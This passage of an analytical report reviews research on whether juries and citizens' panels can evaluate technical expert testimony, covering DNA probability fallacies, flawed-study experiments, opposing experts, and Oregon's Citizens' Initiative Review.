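For the most part, jurors disagree with trial judges no more often in difficult cases than in easier ones, which suggests that they don't often misread difficult evidence. In the newer study, agreement was 76% when the trial judge rated the evidence as low in complexity and 81% when the judge rated it as medium. By the jurors' own ratings, agreement was 84% for low complexity and 75% for medium, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, examined 75 civil and 85 criminal trials and found that agreement was not significantly related to the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law or the quantity of information. Hans infers that jurors' failure to understand the evidence is not the main reason they disagree with trial judges.

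That seems right about disagreement, but it doesn't mean that the juries' verdicts were correct. If complicated testimony misleads both the judge and the jury, they will still agree. Trial judges are mostly laypeople in science too. Hans cites research finding that only 7.35% of US federal judges majored in science or technology in college.

An invented example shows how much error agreement between judges and juries could hide. Suppose that in simple cases the trial judge and the jury are each right 88% of the time, independently, so they agree 79% of the time. In complex cases, suppose a persuasive but mistaken expert misleads them both one time in five, and each is then right only 12% of the time instead of 88%. They still agree 79% of the time, because two parties who are each right 12% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 88% of the time. But each is right in only 73%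 of complex cases.

The agreement studies also contain very few hard cases. Trial judges in the newer study rated the evidence as highly complex in 13 trials with a verdict, and they agreed with the jury in seven of them. With so few trials, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 81%. A high complexity rating doesn't mean that a case involved science, since these were felony trials of all kinds, including drug and weapons cases.

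The comparison by complexity also leaves out hung juries, the juries most likely to have been confused. *Why Do Hung Juries Hang?* (2004) found that members of hung juries were more likely than other jurors to call their trial complex and difficult, but the judges and lawyers saw no such difference. So a judge's rating of complexity may not reflect what confused the jurors.

### What jurors ask experts

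Arizona lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses, which lets researchers see more directly what jurors make of an expert. In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond, Rose and colleagues (2006) studied 50 civil trials there, using video of the testimony and the jury's deliberations. Jurors submitted 829 questions and used almost half of them to check one account against another. One juror asked the height of a man whom an expert had used as a stand-in for the plaintiff when reconstructing the accident.

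Of the jurors' 257 questions for experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. So the jurors mostly asked for central rather than peripheral information.

The jurors' questions are good evidence that they were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they understood, because a juror can ask a sensible question and misunderstand the answer. The figure for credentials may also be low partly because lawyers usually cover an expert's qualifications at the start, leaving jurors little to ask.

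The recorded deliberations partly answer the second worry. Jurors discussed the experts' credentials, but they also argued about whether the experts' testimony was accurate. Hans quotes Diamond's observation that jurors who appeared to understand the evidence better helped the others and tended to be the most influential. Such a jury gives its better-informed members more weight without a formula or a record of their past accuracy, but it has to recognize who they are. The researchers relied on their own impressions, rather than a test, to judge which jurors were better informed.

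Diamond and Salerno conclude in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that juries usually use reasonable strategies to evaluate conflicting evidence, but that these strategies occasionally mislead them.

### Thirteen complex trials

In *Civil Juries and Complex Cases*, Lempert reviewed 13 trials that were complex because of their length or subject and that scholars or journalists had already examined closely. They included disputes over polluted groundwater, junk bonds and trade secrets in chemistry. According to Hans, Lempert judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two poorly defensible.

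The chemistry in the trade secrets case seems to have baffled the jurors. Lempert still found their preferred verdicts sensible, with one exception, because they could decide the case fairly without understanding the evidence as a scientist would.

Lempert put much of the blame for the less defensible verdicts on lawyers and trial judges. In an asbestos trial, several plaintiffs had the lung disease asbestosis, some much more severely than others. Their expert testified that the disease is progressive. The jury concluded that all of them would become as ill as the worst-affected plaintiff, and set damages accordingly. The defence called no witness to explain that the disease varies from person to person. In the groundwater case, the jury asked the trial judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing answer. The jurors guessed wrong and gave inconsistent answers, and their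 decision was later overturned.

The asbestos jury seems to have done what it could with the testimony it had, but its conclusion was wrong, and the jurors had no obvious way to discover that. A contest between two sides protects a panel from a misleading expert only if the other side notices the false impression and corrects it.

Lempert's 11 out of 13 counts defensible verdicts, meaning ones that a reasonable person could reach. That is a lower standard than correctness, so the figure is not an accuracy rate. The trials were also a small set that had already attracted attention.

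### A test of what jurors understood

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) measured comprehension directly in 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, divided into 60 mock juries of eight. Each jury watched a videotaped trial of about an hour, adapted from a real robbery case, and then deliberated. The prosecution relied on mitochondrial DNA from two hairs that police had found in a sweatshirt the robber threw away.

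Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and people inherit it only from their mothers. Relatives in the same maternal line therefore share it, as do some unrelated people, so a match can't identify one person the way a nuclear DNA match can. Most of the jurors had previously heard little or nothing about it. They answered the same eight questions before and after deliberating.

| What jurors had to recognize | Correct before | Correct after |
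|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA is better at proving identity | 89% | 89% |
| Mitochondrial DNA does not come from both parents | 84% | 89% |
| The sequence of base pairs matters | 84% | 83% |
| Mitochondria are not inside the nucleus | 70% | 67% |
| What heteroplasmy is | 68% | 69% |
| A match means the same sequence in two samples | 59% | 67% |
| The test compares about 600 base pairs | 58% | 69% |
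| The match is not irrelevant just because others could also match | 51% | 51% |

Most jurors could also draw a simple conclusion for themselves. The researchers had the defendant mention a half-brother who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. No lawyer or expert pointed out that this ruled out the half-brother as the source of the hairs. After deliberating, 90% of jurors got this right, and nearly every jury discussed the half-brother.

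The jurors had more trouble with the point on which the experts disagreed. Some people carry mitochondrial DNA with more than one sequence, a condition called *heteroplasmy*, so the FBI laboratory did not rule a person out over a difference at a single position. The prosecution's expert testified that only 1 in 5,072 white men would match, but that figure counted only exact matches. The defence expert objected that it should include near matches, since the laboratory would not have excluded those men either. The prosecutor replied that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant had it.

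On the questionnaire, about two-thirds of jurors correctly said that the prosecutor was wrong. But in the recordings, several jurors repeated the prosecutor's argument to their colleagues, and one said that it disposed of much of the defence's case. Judging a disputed argument is a more relevant test than recalling facts that both experts accepted, since juries exist partly to settle such disputes.

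Deliberation raised the average score only from 5.6 to 5.8 out of eight. According to Hans, jurors with less formal education gained most. Discussion may not explain all of the overall gain, because every jury deliberated and no comparison group answered the questions twice without deliberating. Education made a bigger difference than deliberation. Jurors who had taken more science and mathematics courses also scored higher, while those with more reservations about science scored lower.

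In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) showed the same trial to 60 eight-person juries. Of these, 20 (33%) convicted, 26 (43%) acquitted and 14 (23%) could not agree. If there was a single right verdict, at most 26 of the 46 juries that reached a verdict got it right. The researchers had deliberately made the other evidence ambiguous, so this is not a typical error rate, but it does show how much the verdict in a close case can depend on which eight people hear it.

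Jurors who initially favoured conviction understood the DNA evidence slightly better than those who favoured acquittal, averaging 5.9 correct answers compared with 5.4. Before deliberating, 48% of jurors leaned towards guilt and 34% towards acquittal, yet more juries acquitted than convicted. This seems to conflict with the Arizona finding that better-informed jurors have the most influence. One possible explanation is that the burden of proof favours jurors who argue for doubt, however well informed they are.

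### Mistakes with probabilities

One juror in the Delaware experiment dismissed the near matches and concluded "99.98% that it was from him", which is 1 minus 1/5,072. The juror committed the *prosecutor's fallacy*, confusing the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

Suppose 1 person in 100 has a certain DNA type, and a defendant matches a sample of that type. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that there is a 99% chance he left the sample. But if 10,000 people could have left it and no other evidence points to any of them, about 100 people will match in addition to the person who left it. The defendant is one of about 101 people who match, so the chance that he is the source is about 1%.

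Other evidence changes the answer. If the true source is certain to match and the laboratory makes no mistakes, then

odds after the match = odds before the match × 1 / (share of other people who would match).

| Chance that he is the source, from other evidence | After a match that 1 in 100 share | After a match that 1 in 5,072 share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
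| 10% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.98% |

The juror's 99.98% is therefore correct only if the other evidence had already made it 50% likely that the hairs were the defendant's. The figure also does not account for the near matches. Even if the hairs were the defendant's, that would not prove that the defendant robbed the bank.

The *defence attorney's fallacy* is the opposite mistake of dismissing a match because many other people would match too. In the example with 10,000 people, about 100 others would match, but the match still raises the chance that the defendant is the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 101. Only 51% of the Delaware jurors rejected a statement of this fallacy, and deliberation did not change that figure.

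Hans and colleagues note that people in experiments tend to give DNA matches less weight than probability theory prescribes. This isn't always a mistake, because the formula leaves out laboratory errors and tampering unless somebody adds them. For example, if the laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1 in 100 people who don't match, a reported match multiplies the odds by about 98 instead of 5,072. Hans cites an experiment in which mock jurors' beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave a match.

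How an expert words a number also matters. People find a match more impressive when its probability is given as .001 than as 1 in 1,000, although the two are equal. People who are less comfortable with numbers are also less likely to see that 10% and "10 out of 100" are equal. Hans recommends that experts show jurors tables that combine the probabilities for them, and that lawyers point out when two figures mean the same thing.

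### What helps jurors understand

The Delaware experiment also tested several changes to trial procedure. Ten juries had no aids, and ten had all four. The others, in groups of ten, could either take notes, submit questions to DNA experts, use a checklist of the issues, or consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Jurors said every aid improved their understanding, but Dann and colleagues found that the notebooks improved it, and Hans credits the checklists as well. Taking notes and asking questions brought no measurable benefit.

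Those two aids may help more in a long trial than in an hour of video. When Heuer and Penrod assigned procedures at random in real trials, jurors' questions were the most helpful aid with complex evidence and law. But they relied on questionnaires rather than tests of comprehension, and the Delaware jurors' praise for all four aids shows why that matters. In a national survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, American courts allowed jurors' questions in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

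Since education made such a difference in Delaware, courts could instead choose better-educated jurors for technical cases. England and the United States once used such "special juries" routinely. Hans advises against reviving them, partly because knowledge can help people defend what they already believe. In one study of opinion on climate change, people who knew more science evaluated the evidence with more bias. She also cites research linking diverse juries to better fact-finding.

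Courts could avoid having to select special jurors by teaching ordinary ones the background before the experts testify. Trial judges in patent cases already get such tutorials, usually arranged by the two sides. In a small study, a video tutorial for patent jurors greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected to the video because they thought it favoured the patent office's view.

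## Can jurors tell a sound study from a flawed one?

In a mock trial, researchers can control whether an expert's evidence is sound. They give some jurors testimony based on a sound study and others the same testimony with a planted flaw. Jurors show sensitivity if they believe the sound version more. In these experiments, jurors noticed some basic flaws but missed subtler ones, and noticing a flaw often did not affect their verdict.

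### Central and peripheral processing

Most of these experiments build on a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, described in *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017). People can process a message *centrally*, by examining its content, or *peripherally*, by relying on cues such as credentials. Central processing takes effort, so people need to be both able to follow the message and motivated to try. Otherwise, they tend to fall back on peripheral cues. One version of the theory, the elaboration likelihood model, treats the two routes as alternatives, while another, the heuristic-systematic model, allows people to use both at once.

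Motivation varies from person to person. Psychologists measure it with a *need for cognition* questionnaire, which asks, for example, whether people prefer difficult and important tasks to ones that take little thought.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers independently varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

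The study had only 13 or 14 jurors per combination, too few to estimate the size of the effect well. The jurors were also not necessarily wrong to rely on credentials. Goldman counts credentials as evidence, and a juror who can't follow the argument has little else to go on. Credentials mislead a jury when the expert with better credentials has the worse study, and this experiment did not test how often jurors are misled this way.

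Jurors also seem to give a lot of weight to a forensic examiner's experience. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes three experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer in which mock jurors watched a filmed trial with fingerprint or bite-mark evidence. The examiner's experience influenced their opinions more than whether scientists had validated the method, though it did not seem to affect their verdicts. When the examiner admitted the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave bite-mark evidence less weight but found fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suggested that they already trusted fingerprints more.

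People can examine a study's methods closely and still judge them unfairly. Hans describes a classic experiment in which people read detailed accounts of two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and reading both left them further apart. Law students and state trial judges showed a similar bias in a later study.

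### Which flaws jurors notice

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) planted three different flaws in a simulated lawsuit over a hostile workplace. The plaintiff's expert described her study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. Men looked at advertisements, and then a woman interviewed them. In the sound version, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones, and the interviewer did not know who had seen which. Each flawed version changed one thing:

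- **Missing control group.** All the men saw sexualised advertisements, so the expert had nobody to compare them with.
- **Confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference in behaviour might have been due to the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations might have affected the results.

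Jurors rated the sound study higher than the one with no control group, and they found the expert more credible when presenting the sound study. They did not reliably rate a study lower for a confound or experimenter bias, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

A later experiment with 223 Californians simulated a trial for child sexual abuse, in which the defence expert described a study of how suggestive questions distort children's memories. The experiment tested the same three kinds of flaw, and jurors again reliably marked the study down only when it had no control group.

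The jurors did remember the details of the other flaws, however. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% recalled that the interviewer knew what the study was expected to find. Of those who read the confounded version, 86% recalled that the two groups of children were asked about different things. They knew the facts but didn't treat them as reasons to doubt the study. An aid that only helps jurors remember testimony would not solve this problem.

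These jurors' ratings of the confounded and biased studies did not differ reliably from their ratings of either the sound study or the one with no control group. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, so the results don't establish that the jurors failed to notice the subtler flaws.

Jurors don't always notice a missing control group either. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, its absence affected only jurors with a high need for cognition. Kovera's review of the research, *Making Science Clear in Court*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, is more pessimistic than the individual results suggest. It lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognize.

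Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, tested other signs of quality. They gave people short descriptions of criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Laypeople had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in those with about 10. They had no more confidence in studies whose plans had been registered in advance than in those without registered plans, and no more in a replication or a meta-analysis (which combines the results of many studies) than in a single original study. People with doctorates rated replications and meta-analyses higher, but advance registration made no difference to their ratings either.

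None of these features affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was. Wiechert and colleagues caution that their participants read brief summaries, without opposing arguments or discussion. But in the hostile-workplace experiment, too, jurors could rate a study lower without changing their verdict.

Jurors may judge studies better than their verdicts suggest. A verdict depends on many things besides one study, so a juror could reasonably discount the study and still vote the same way. A yes-or-no verdict also hides small changes in belief. To find out whether jurors act on the quality of the science, researchers need a trial in which the verdict depends on it.

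### When a second expert disagrees

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. If some got through, the justices expected cross-examination and contrary evidence, such as an opposing expert's testimony, to keep it from misleading the jury.

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors tell a sound study from a flawed one. Their mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on one or the other. Some transcripts included no other expert, while others included a prosecution expert who either gave standard opposing testimony or addressed the methods of the defence expert's study. If the opposing expert had helped jurors tell the two apart, the opposing testimony should have hurt the defence more when its study was flawed.

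Instead, jurors convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, regardless of whether the study was sound or the opposing expert discussed its methods. Kovera, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, explains that the opposing expert made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research, and they then doubted both experts. Similarly, in this report's earlier example, a general warning about bad science made the judge reject sound and flawed claims alike.

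Jurors who heard the methods criticised rated the sound study somewhat higher than the flawed one, but the difference was only marginally significant. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) had already reported three studies using other material, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. In those studies too, a traditional opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony.

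Studies of forensic evidence seem to give a more encouraging answer. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults a mock robbery trial and varied the fingerprint evidence. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the study, gives the conviction rates:

| What jurors heard | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% |
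| The prosecution's fingerprint expert only | 76% |
| A defence expert on the general risk of error in fingerprint comparison | 58% |
| A defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| A defence expert who concluded that the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The general criticism of the method reversed 18 of those points, and the expert who excluded the defendant reversed 44. The 44-point reversal is close to what should happen, since two equally credible experts with opposite conclusions should roughly cancel out.

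Jurors' estimates also varied with which mistake they thought was worse. After the expert called the print too poor to compare, jurors who thought a wrongful acquittal was worse than a wrongful conviction put the chance that the defendant committed the robbery at 69% on average, while other jurors put it at about 55%. When the expert excluded the defendant as the source of the print, the groups' averages were much closer, between 48% and 53%.

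*The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony* (Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, 2024) found a similar effect with testimony from experts who match bullets to guns. Most participants would convict on an examiner's unchallenged testimony, but guilty verdicts fell significantly when the defence called its own expert. In another experiment, 155 mock jurors heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison. They acquitted more often when a defence expert explained the testimony's limits, but instructions from the trial judge had no effect on verdicts.

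These results don't contradict Levett and Kovera, because the experiments measured different things. Levett and Kovera varied whether the original study was sound, so they could see whether the opposing expert helped jurors tell the difference. The forensic experiments varied the rebuttal and did not compare correct matches with mistaken ones. They show that a defence expert can persuade jurors to doubt forensic evidence, but one who challenged a correct match might have persuaded them just as well.

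The content of the rebuttals also differed. A defence expert who examines the print and reaches a different conclusion gives jurors new evidence about the case. When an expert only criticises the method, jurors have to work out how much the criticism matters, and this kind of rebuttal had the smallest effect in the fingerprint study. In the firearms study, defence experts lowered jurors' belief both in the particular examination and in firearms examination generally. This could be the same broad scepticism that Levett and Kovera found, or it could be justified, since scientific organisations have questioned examiners' claims that they can trace a bullet to one specific gun. A further experiment could distinguish these explanations by including matches known to be correct and checking whether the rebuttal reduces jurors' belief in them less than in other matches.

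### Thirty-two juries and two rat studies

Salerno and colleagues ran an experiment in which juries deliberated and the verdict did depend on the science. They recruited 192 students who had scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition, and formed 32 six-person juries, each with three high scorers and three low scorers.

The researchers adapted the PCB trial from Cooper and colleagues. In it, a man claimed that exposure to PCBs at work had given him colon cancer, and nobody disputed the exposure. One expert presented a study linking PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other presented a study that found no link. The strong study had a control group, dosed the rats in a realistic way, and had passed peer review. The weak study had none of these features.

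The experts had similar credentials, fees and records of testifying. Half of the juries heard the strong study from the plaintiff's expert and half from the defence's. A jury therefore couldn't get the right answer by favouring one side or the more distinguished scientist. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their qualifications, their pay and how often they testified. For 16 of the juries, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weak study.

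Only 13 of the 32 juries (about 40%) agreed on the verdict that the better science supported. About a fifth failed to agree within the half-hour limit, and the rest were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

The researchers' definition of the right verdict is somewhat debatable, because a juror could accept that PCBs cause cancer in rats and still doubt that they caused this man's cancer. But that doubt can't explain errors in the other half of the trials, where the strong study found no link.

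Jurors rated each expert's credibility on a six-point scale before and after deliberating. The difference between the two ratings directly measures sensitivity.

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert, before → after | Weak expert, before → after | Strong expert's lead, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed the study's flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 | 0.07 → 1.55 |
| Covered only credentials, pay and past testimony | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 | −0.24 → 0.40 |

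Jurors who had heard the flaws exposed in cross-examination still rated the two experts almost equally at first. During deliberation they came to trust the strong expert more and the weak expert less, whereas Levett and Kovera's jurors had simply become sceptical of both. In the researchers' statistical model, these jurors also grew more confident in the right verdict, whatever their need for cognition. When cross-examination had not exposed the flaws, jurors with a low need for cognition seemed to become less accurate as they deliberated, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

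The raw averages for verdicts are less clear. On a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one), jurors who had heard the flaws exposed moved from 16.3 to 17.5, and the others moved from 15.3 to 16.5, so both groups gained about 1.2 points. The averages also suggest that most individuals favoured the right verdict, which is hard to reconcile with the juries' decisions. The credibility ratings are therefore better evidence that exposing the flaws made deliberation more useful.

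The researchers classified 1,642 comments jurors made about the experts. About 80% concerned central information, such as the missing control group, and 14% concerned peripheral information, most often credentials and how often an expert had testified for one side. In another 3%, jurors explicitly dismissed peripheral information, for example by pointing out that both experts had been paid.

Juries that spent more of their time on peripheral information were more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that some jurors can't follow an argument about control groups, or don't find it convincing. Another juror who has recognized the better study may win them over by adding that the other expert usually testifies for companies. The remark has no bearing on the quality of either study, but it helps the jury agree on the better one.

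To check this, the researchers looked at who had made the comments. In juries that had heard the flaws exposed, peripheral comments were associated with a correct verdict when they came from jurors who already favoured it, but not when they came from jurors on the wrong side. The more jurors on the wrong side relied on such comments, the less persuasive their fellow jurors found them. In the other juries, it made no difference who made the comments.

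The statistics behind this are fragile. If peripheral comments had no connection with verdicts, a result at least as strong as the main one would still occur by chance 4.8% of the time (p = .048), just under the conventional 5% cutoff. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, −0.22 to 12.61, includes zero, which would normally mean that the result is not significant. With 32 juries, a different verdict from one of them could have changed the conclusion. The analysis of who made the comments has a smaller p-value, but it rests on only 16 juries, and all six members of a jury share the same verdict.

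The researchers also didn't control what juries talked about, so the comments and the verdict may have a common cause. In an unplanned analysis, juries that made more comments overall were less likely to get the verdict right. Perhaps juries in which most members quickly saw the flaws argued about them less, so peripheral remarks made up a larger share of a shorter discussion.

Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to actual trials. The researchers balanced the experts' credentials and pay so that these favoured neither side. In a trial where the expert with the weak study has the more impressive career, the jurors who wrongly side with that expert will have the better peripheral arguments.

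### What cross-examination can do

Cross-examination has helped jurors recognize some flaws but not others. Kovera's review reports that well-informed questioning helped them notice a missing control group. It did not help when a study's measures failed to capture what they were supposed to, or when an expert had used an unreliable psychological test. In experiments by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, described in CSAFE's *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, cross-examination did not consistently lead jurors to discount a firearms examiner's conclusions.

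One likely reason for the difference is that a lawyer can explain a missing control group in a sentence, and jurors can then see why it matters. Other flaws take more explaining. An opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive to flaws in a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera. The expert used a visual demonstration to go through each flaw and show how it undermined the conclusions. Such a demonstration supplies the understanding that jurors lacked in the child abuse experiment, where they remembered the relevant facts but didn't see what was wrong with them.

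Lawyers have to notice a flaw before they can explain it. When Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the hostile-workplace expert's study, 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude it, whether it was sound or not. They rarely planned to question the expert about flaws in the study's design, and they challenged the design as often when the study was sound as when it was flawed. Trial judges did no better at telling the versions apart. They said they would admit the sound study 17% of the time and the one with experimenter bias 24%.

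Salerno's juries had an advantage because the researchers knew which study was weak and wrote a cross-examination that criticised only that study's methods. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would attack the strong study too, perhaps with objections that sound just as scientific, and AI systems in a debate can do the same. The experiment shows that valid criticism can help a jury, but it did not test whether jurors can tell valid criticism from spurious criticism.

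## How do citizens' panels handle disputed technical claims?

Members of a citizens' panel can often ask for documents and question experts over several days, and they can sometimes choose the witnesses, whereas jurors have to rely on the evidence that lawyers present. Researchers who checked such panels' factual statements found few errors. But the panels avoided errors partly by leaving disputed questions open, and what they learned depended on who was willing to testify.

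### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

In 2009, Oregon's legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review to give voters reliable information about ballot measures, which are proposed laws that voters decide on themselves. For each review, the organisers choose about 24 registered voters at random, adjusting the sample to match the electorate on characteristics such as age, education and party. The panel spends up to five days questioning neutral experts and advocates on both sides, and discussing the evidence. It then writes a one-page statement with its main factual findings and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters.

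Panel members usually vote on the measure too, but that vote is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends on values as well as facts. Their individual findings are easier to check. In 2014, panels in Oregon and Colorado reviewed similar proposals to label genetically modified food and heard some of the same advocates, but Oregon's panel voted 11–9 against and Colorado's voted 11–9 in favour.

### Checking the panels' statements

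Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, checked whether each assertion in the statements from nine reviews was verifiable, supported by the evidence presented to the panel, and consistent with the text of the measure and other public information. On average, 98.0% of sentences had no problem.

| Review | Members for and against the measure | Sentences without a problem | Problems |
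|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences, Oregon 2010 | 3–21 | 100% | None |
| Medical marijuana, Oregon 2010 | 13–11 | 100% | None |
| Private casinos, Oregon 2012 | 7–17 | 96.6% | Wrong share of revenue for the state lottery |
| Corporate tax refunds, Oregon 2012 | 19–5 | 100% | None |
| Ban on genetically modified crops, Jackson County 2014 | 14–6 | 97.5% | Claim that the measure allowed "frivolous" lawsuits |
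| Open primaries, Oregon 2014 | 5–14 | 100% | None |
| Food labels, Oregon 2014 | 9–11 | 91.3% | Claim about a label that the measure did not require, and a policy recommendation listed as a finding |
| Food labels, Colorado 2014 | 11–9 | 100% | None |
| City pensions, Phoenix 2014 | 8–11 | 96.9% | Policy recommendation listed as a finding |

The casino panel wrongly wrote that 25 cents of every dollar of a private casino's revenue would go to the state lottery. The casino would have paid 25 cents to the state, and the lottery would have received 80% of that, or 20 cents. All 24 members, who had seen the same documents and heard the same witnesses, endorsed the wrong figure.

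All three factual errors were about a measure's legal effects. A checker can look those up, unlike the answers to many of the other questions, such as how a casino would affect the local economy.

Gastil, Reedy and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the 2016 Arizona Citizens’ Initiative Review Pilot on Proposition 205*, examined a four-day review of a proposal to legalise marijuana. They compared the 22-member panel's statement with the measure and with the witnesses' testimony, and found no contradictions with the measure and no clear factual errors.

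Yet a statement can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The Arizona panel wrote that recreational marijuana "may impact public safety" because the state had no breathalyser-type device to detect it. That was accurate, but the members had also learned that police already used blood tests, and that other states had no strong evidence of a substantial rise in impaired driving. They left both facts out. They also deleted the Yes campaign's economic estimates, which seemed inaccurate, without replacing them with better ones.

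After the panel members had finished, the review's sponsor changed "would" to "could" in two of the published claims, including one about tax revenue. The sponsor, a policy institute legally required to stay non-partisan, worried that "would" might amount to campaigning.

These checks count the false claims a panel made but not the true claims it rejected, so a panel that wrote only "experts disagree" could get a perfect score. The researchers also checked claims partly against the evidence the panel had heard, so they could have missed a mistake that all the witnesses shared.

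### Verifiability as a test

*Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) used recordings of Oregon's two 2012 panels to study how the members decided what to believe. One was the casino panel. The other considered a measure to change the "kicker", a rule that returned tax revenue to taxpayers when it exceeded the state's forecast by more than 2%. The measure would have sent the corporate share to schools instead.

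On the first day, the members practised on an invented dispute about demolishing a historic courthouse and listed what makes information reliable. Their lists included neutrality, relevance, clarity and verifiability. Once they were working on real claims, verifiability became the main test. Members regarded a claim as verifiable if it came with a document, a concrete number or a named source that they could check, though they did not always do so.

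This test protected the casino panel from a misleading legal argument. Opponents of the measure told the panel that agreements between Oregon and its Native American tribes prohibited private casinos. Members asked to see this in writing, and a state official sent them an agreement with one of the tribes. It released the tribe from running a community benefit fund if Oregon changed its constitution to allow casinos, but did not promise that the state would never do so. Over the objections of the tribes' advocates, the panel concluded that the agreements did not prohibit private casinos, and all 24 members endorsed this finding. (The finding covers all nine tribes, although the agreement that Rountree describes was only an example.)

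The members were also less concerned about a witness's bias than their lists suggested. The kicker panel considered inviting a school finance expert who supported the measure. Members agreed that she was biased, but she could answer their questions about reserve funds, and one said her bias wasn't a problem if they knew her position. When a former police chief testified against casinos, members complained about both her bias and the lack of facts behind her claims. In both cases they considered the information itself as well as its source.

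The same test made the panel reluctant to endorse predictions. A draft finding stated that private casinos "would" reduce the tribal casinos' revenues. Economists for the two sides had given conflicting projections, and the panel changed "would" to "could" after one member argued that the evidence didn't support "would". Voters rejected the measure, so the prediction was never tested, but it was reasonable because the new casinos would have competed for the same customers. Voters learn almost nothing from "could", since it is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance.

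The panel would have done better to use "would likely" for the tribal casinos, as it did in another finding, where 23 members agreed that the lottery and nearby businesses with lottery terminals "would likely lose money" to a private casino. The 17 members who opposed the measure used even more definite wording in their own section of the statement, writing that it "will negatively impact" the tribal casinos' revenue. Many members evidently believed the prediction but did not think it met the standard for a finding.

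The lottery figures show a second weakness of the test. The panel reported that the lottery received about 65 cents of every dollar from its own terminals and would receive 25 cents from a private casino. One member suggested adding that a casino would have to take in about 2.5 times as much as the terminals to replace the lost money. The panel left this out because it depended on assumptions about how gamblers would behave. So voters got two numbers without the inference that made them useful, and one of the numbers was wrong. The lottery would actually have received 20 cents, so the casino would have had to take in 3.25 times as much. The members trusted the 25-cent figure because they could have checked it, but no one caught the error.

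Panelists also sometimes trusted a named source instead of checking a claim. When a member of the kicker panel objected to a claim that repeal would not affect businesses, others defended the claim because it came from a research institute, which one said made it "factual". The statement included a similar claim credited to the institute, with the support of 18 members. They may have been right, but they were judging the claim by its source rather than its merits.

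The panels probably lacked the evidence to answer some of the questions they left open. But a panel that draws no conclusion whenever experts disagree is easy to exploit, because a campaign that can't refute an unwelcome finding can hire an expert to dispute it. Rountree raises this concern about manufactured controversy and suggests that panels could decide more clearly who has to prove what.

One member of the casino panel asked a doctor whether any research showed that casinos increase problem gambling, and the doctor knew of none. The member argued that the claim should therefore be left out of the findings, but he couldn't persuade the whole panel. The seven members who supported the measure later wrote that research "has shown" that a casino does not in itself increase gambling behaviour. That claim is stronger than the doctor's answer supports, since a lack of evidence for an effect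 does not show that the effect is absent.

### Who chooses the witnesses?

A panel can test only the claims and evidence it receives. Oregon's early panels heard from neutral witnesses who could confirm or debunk the advocates' claims, or explain that nobody could predict a policy's effects precisely. In 2014, the organisers largely dropped these witnesses and shortened the reviews to four days. They also gave each panel a list of claims to edit and rank, mostly written by the advocates.

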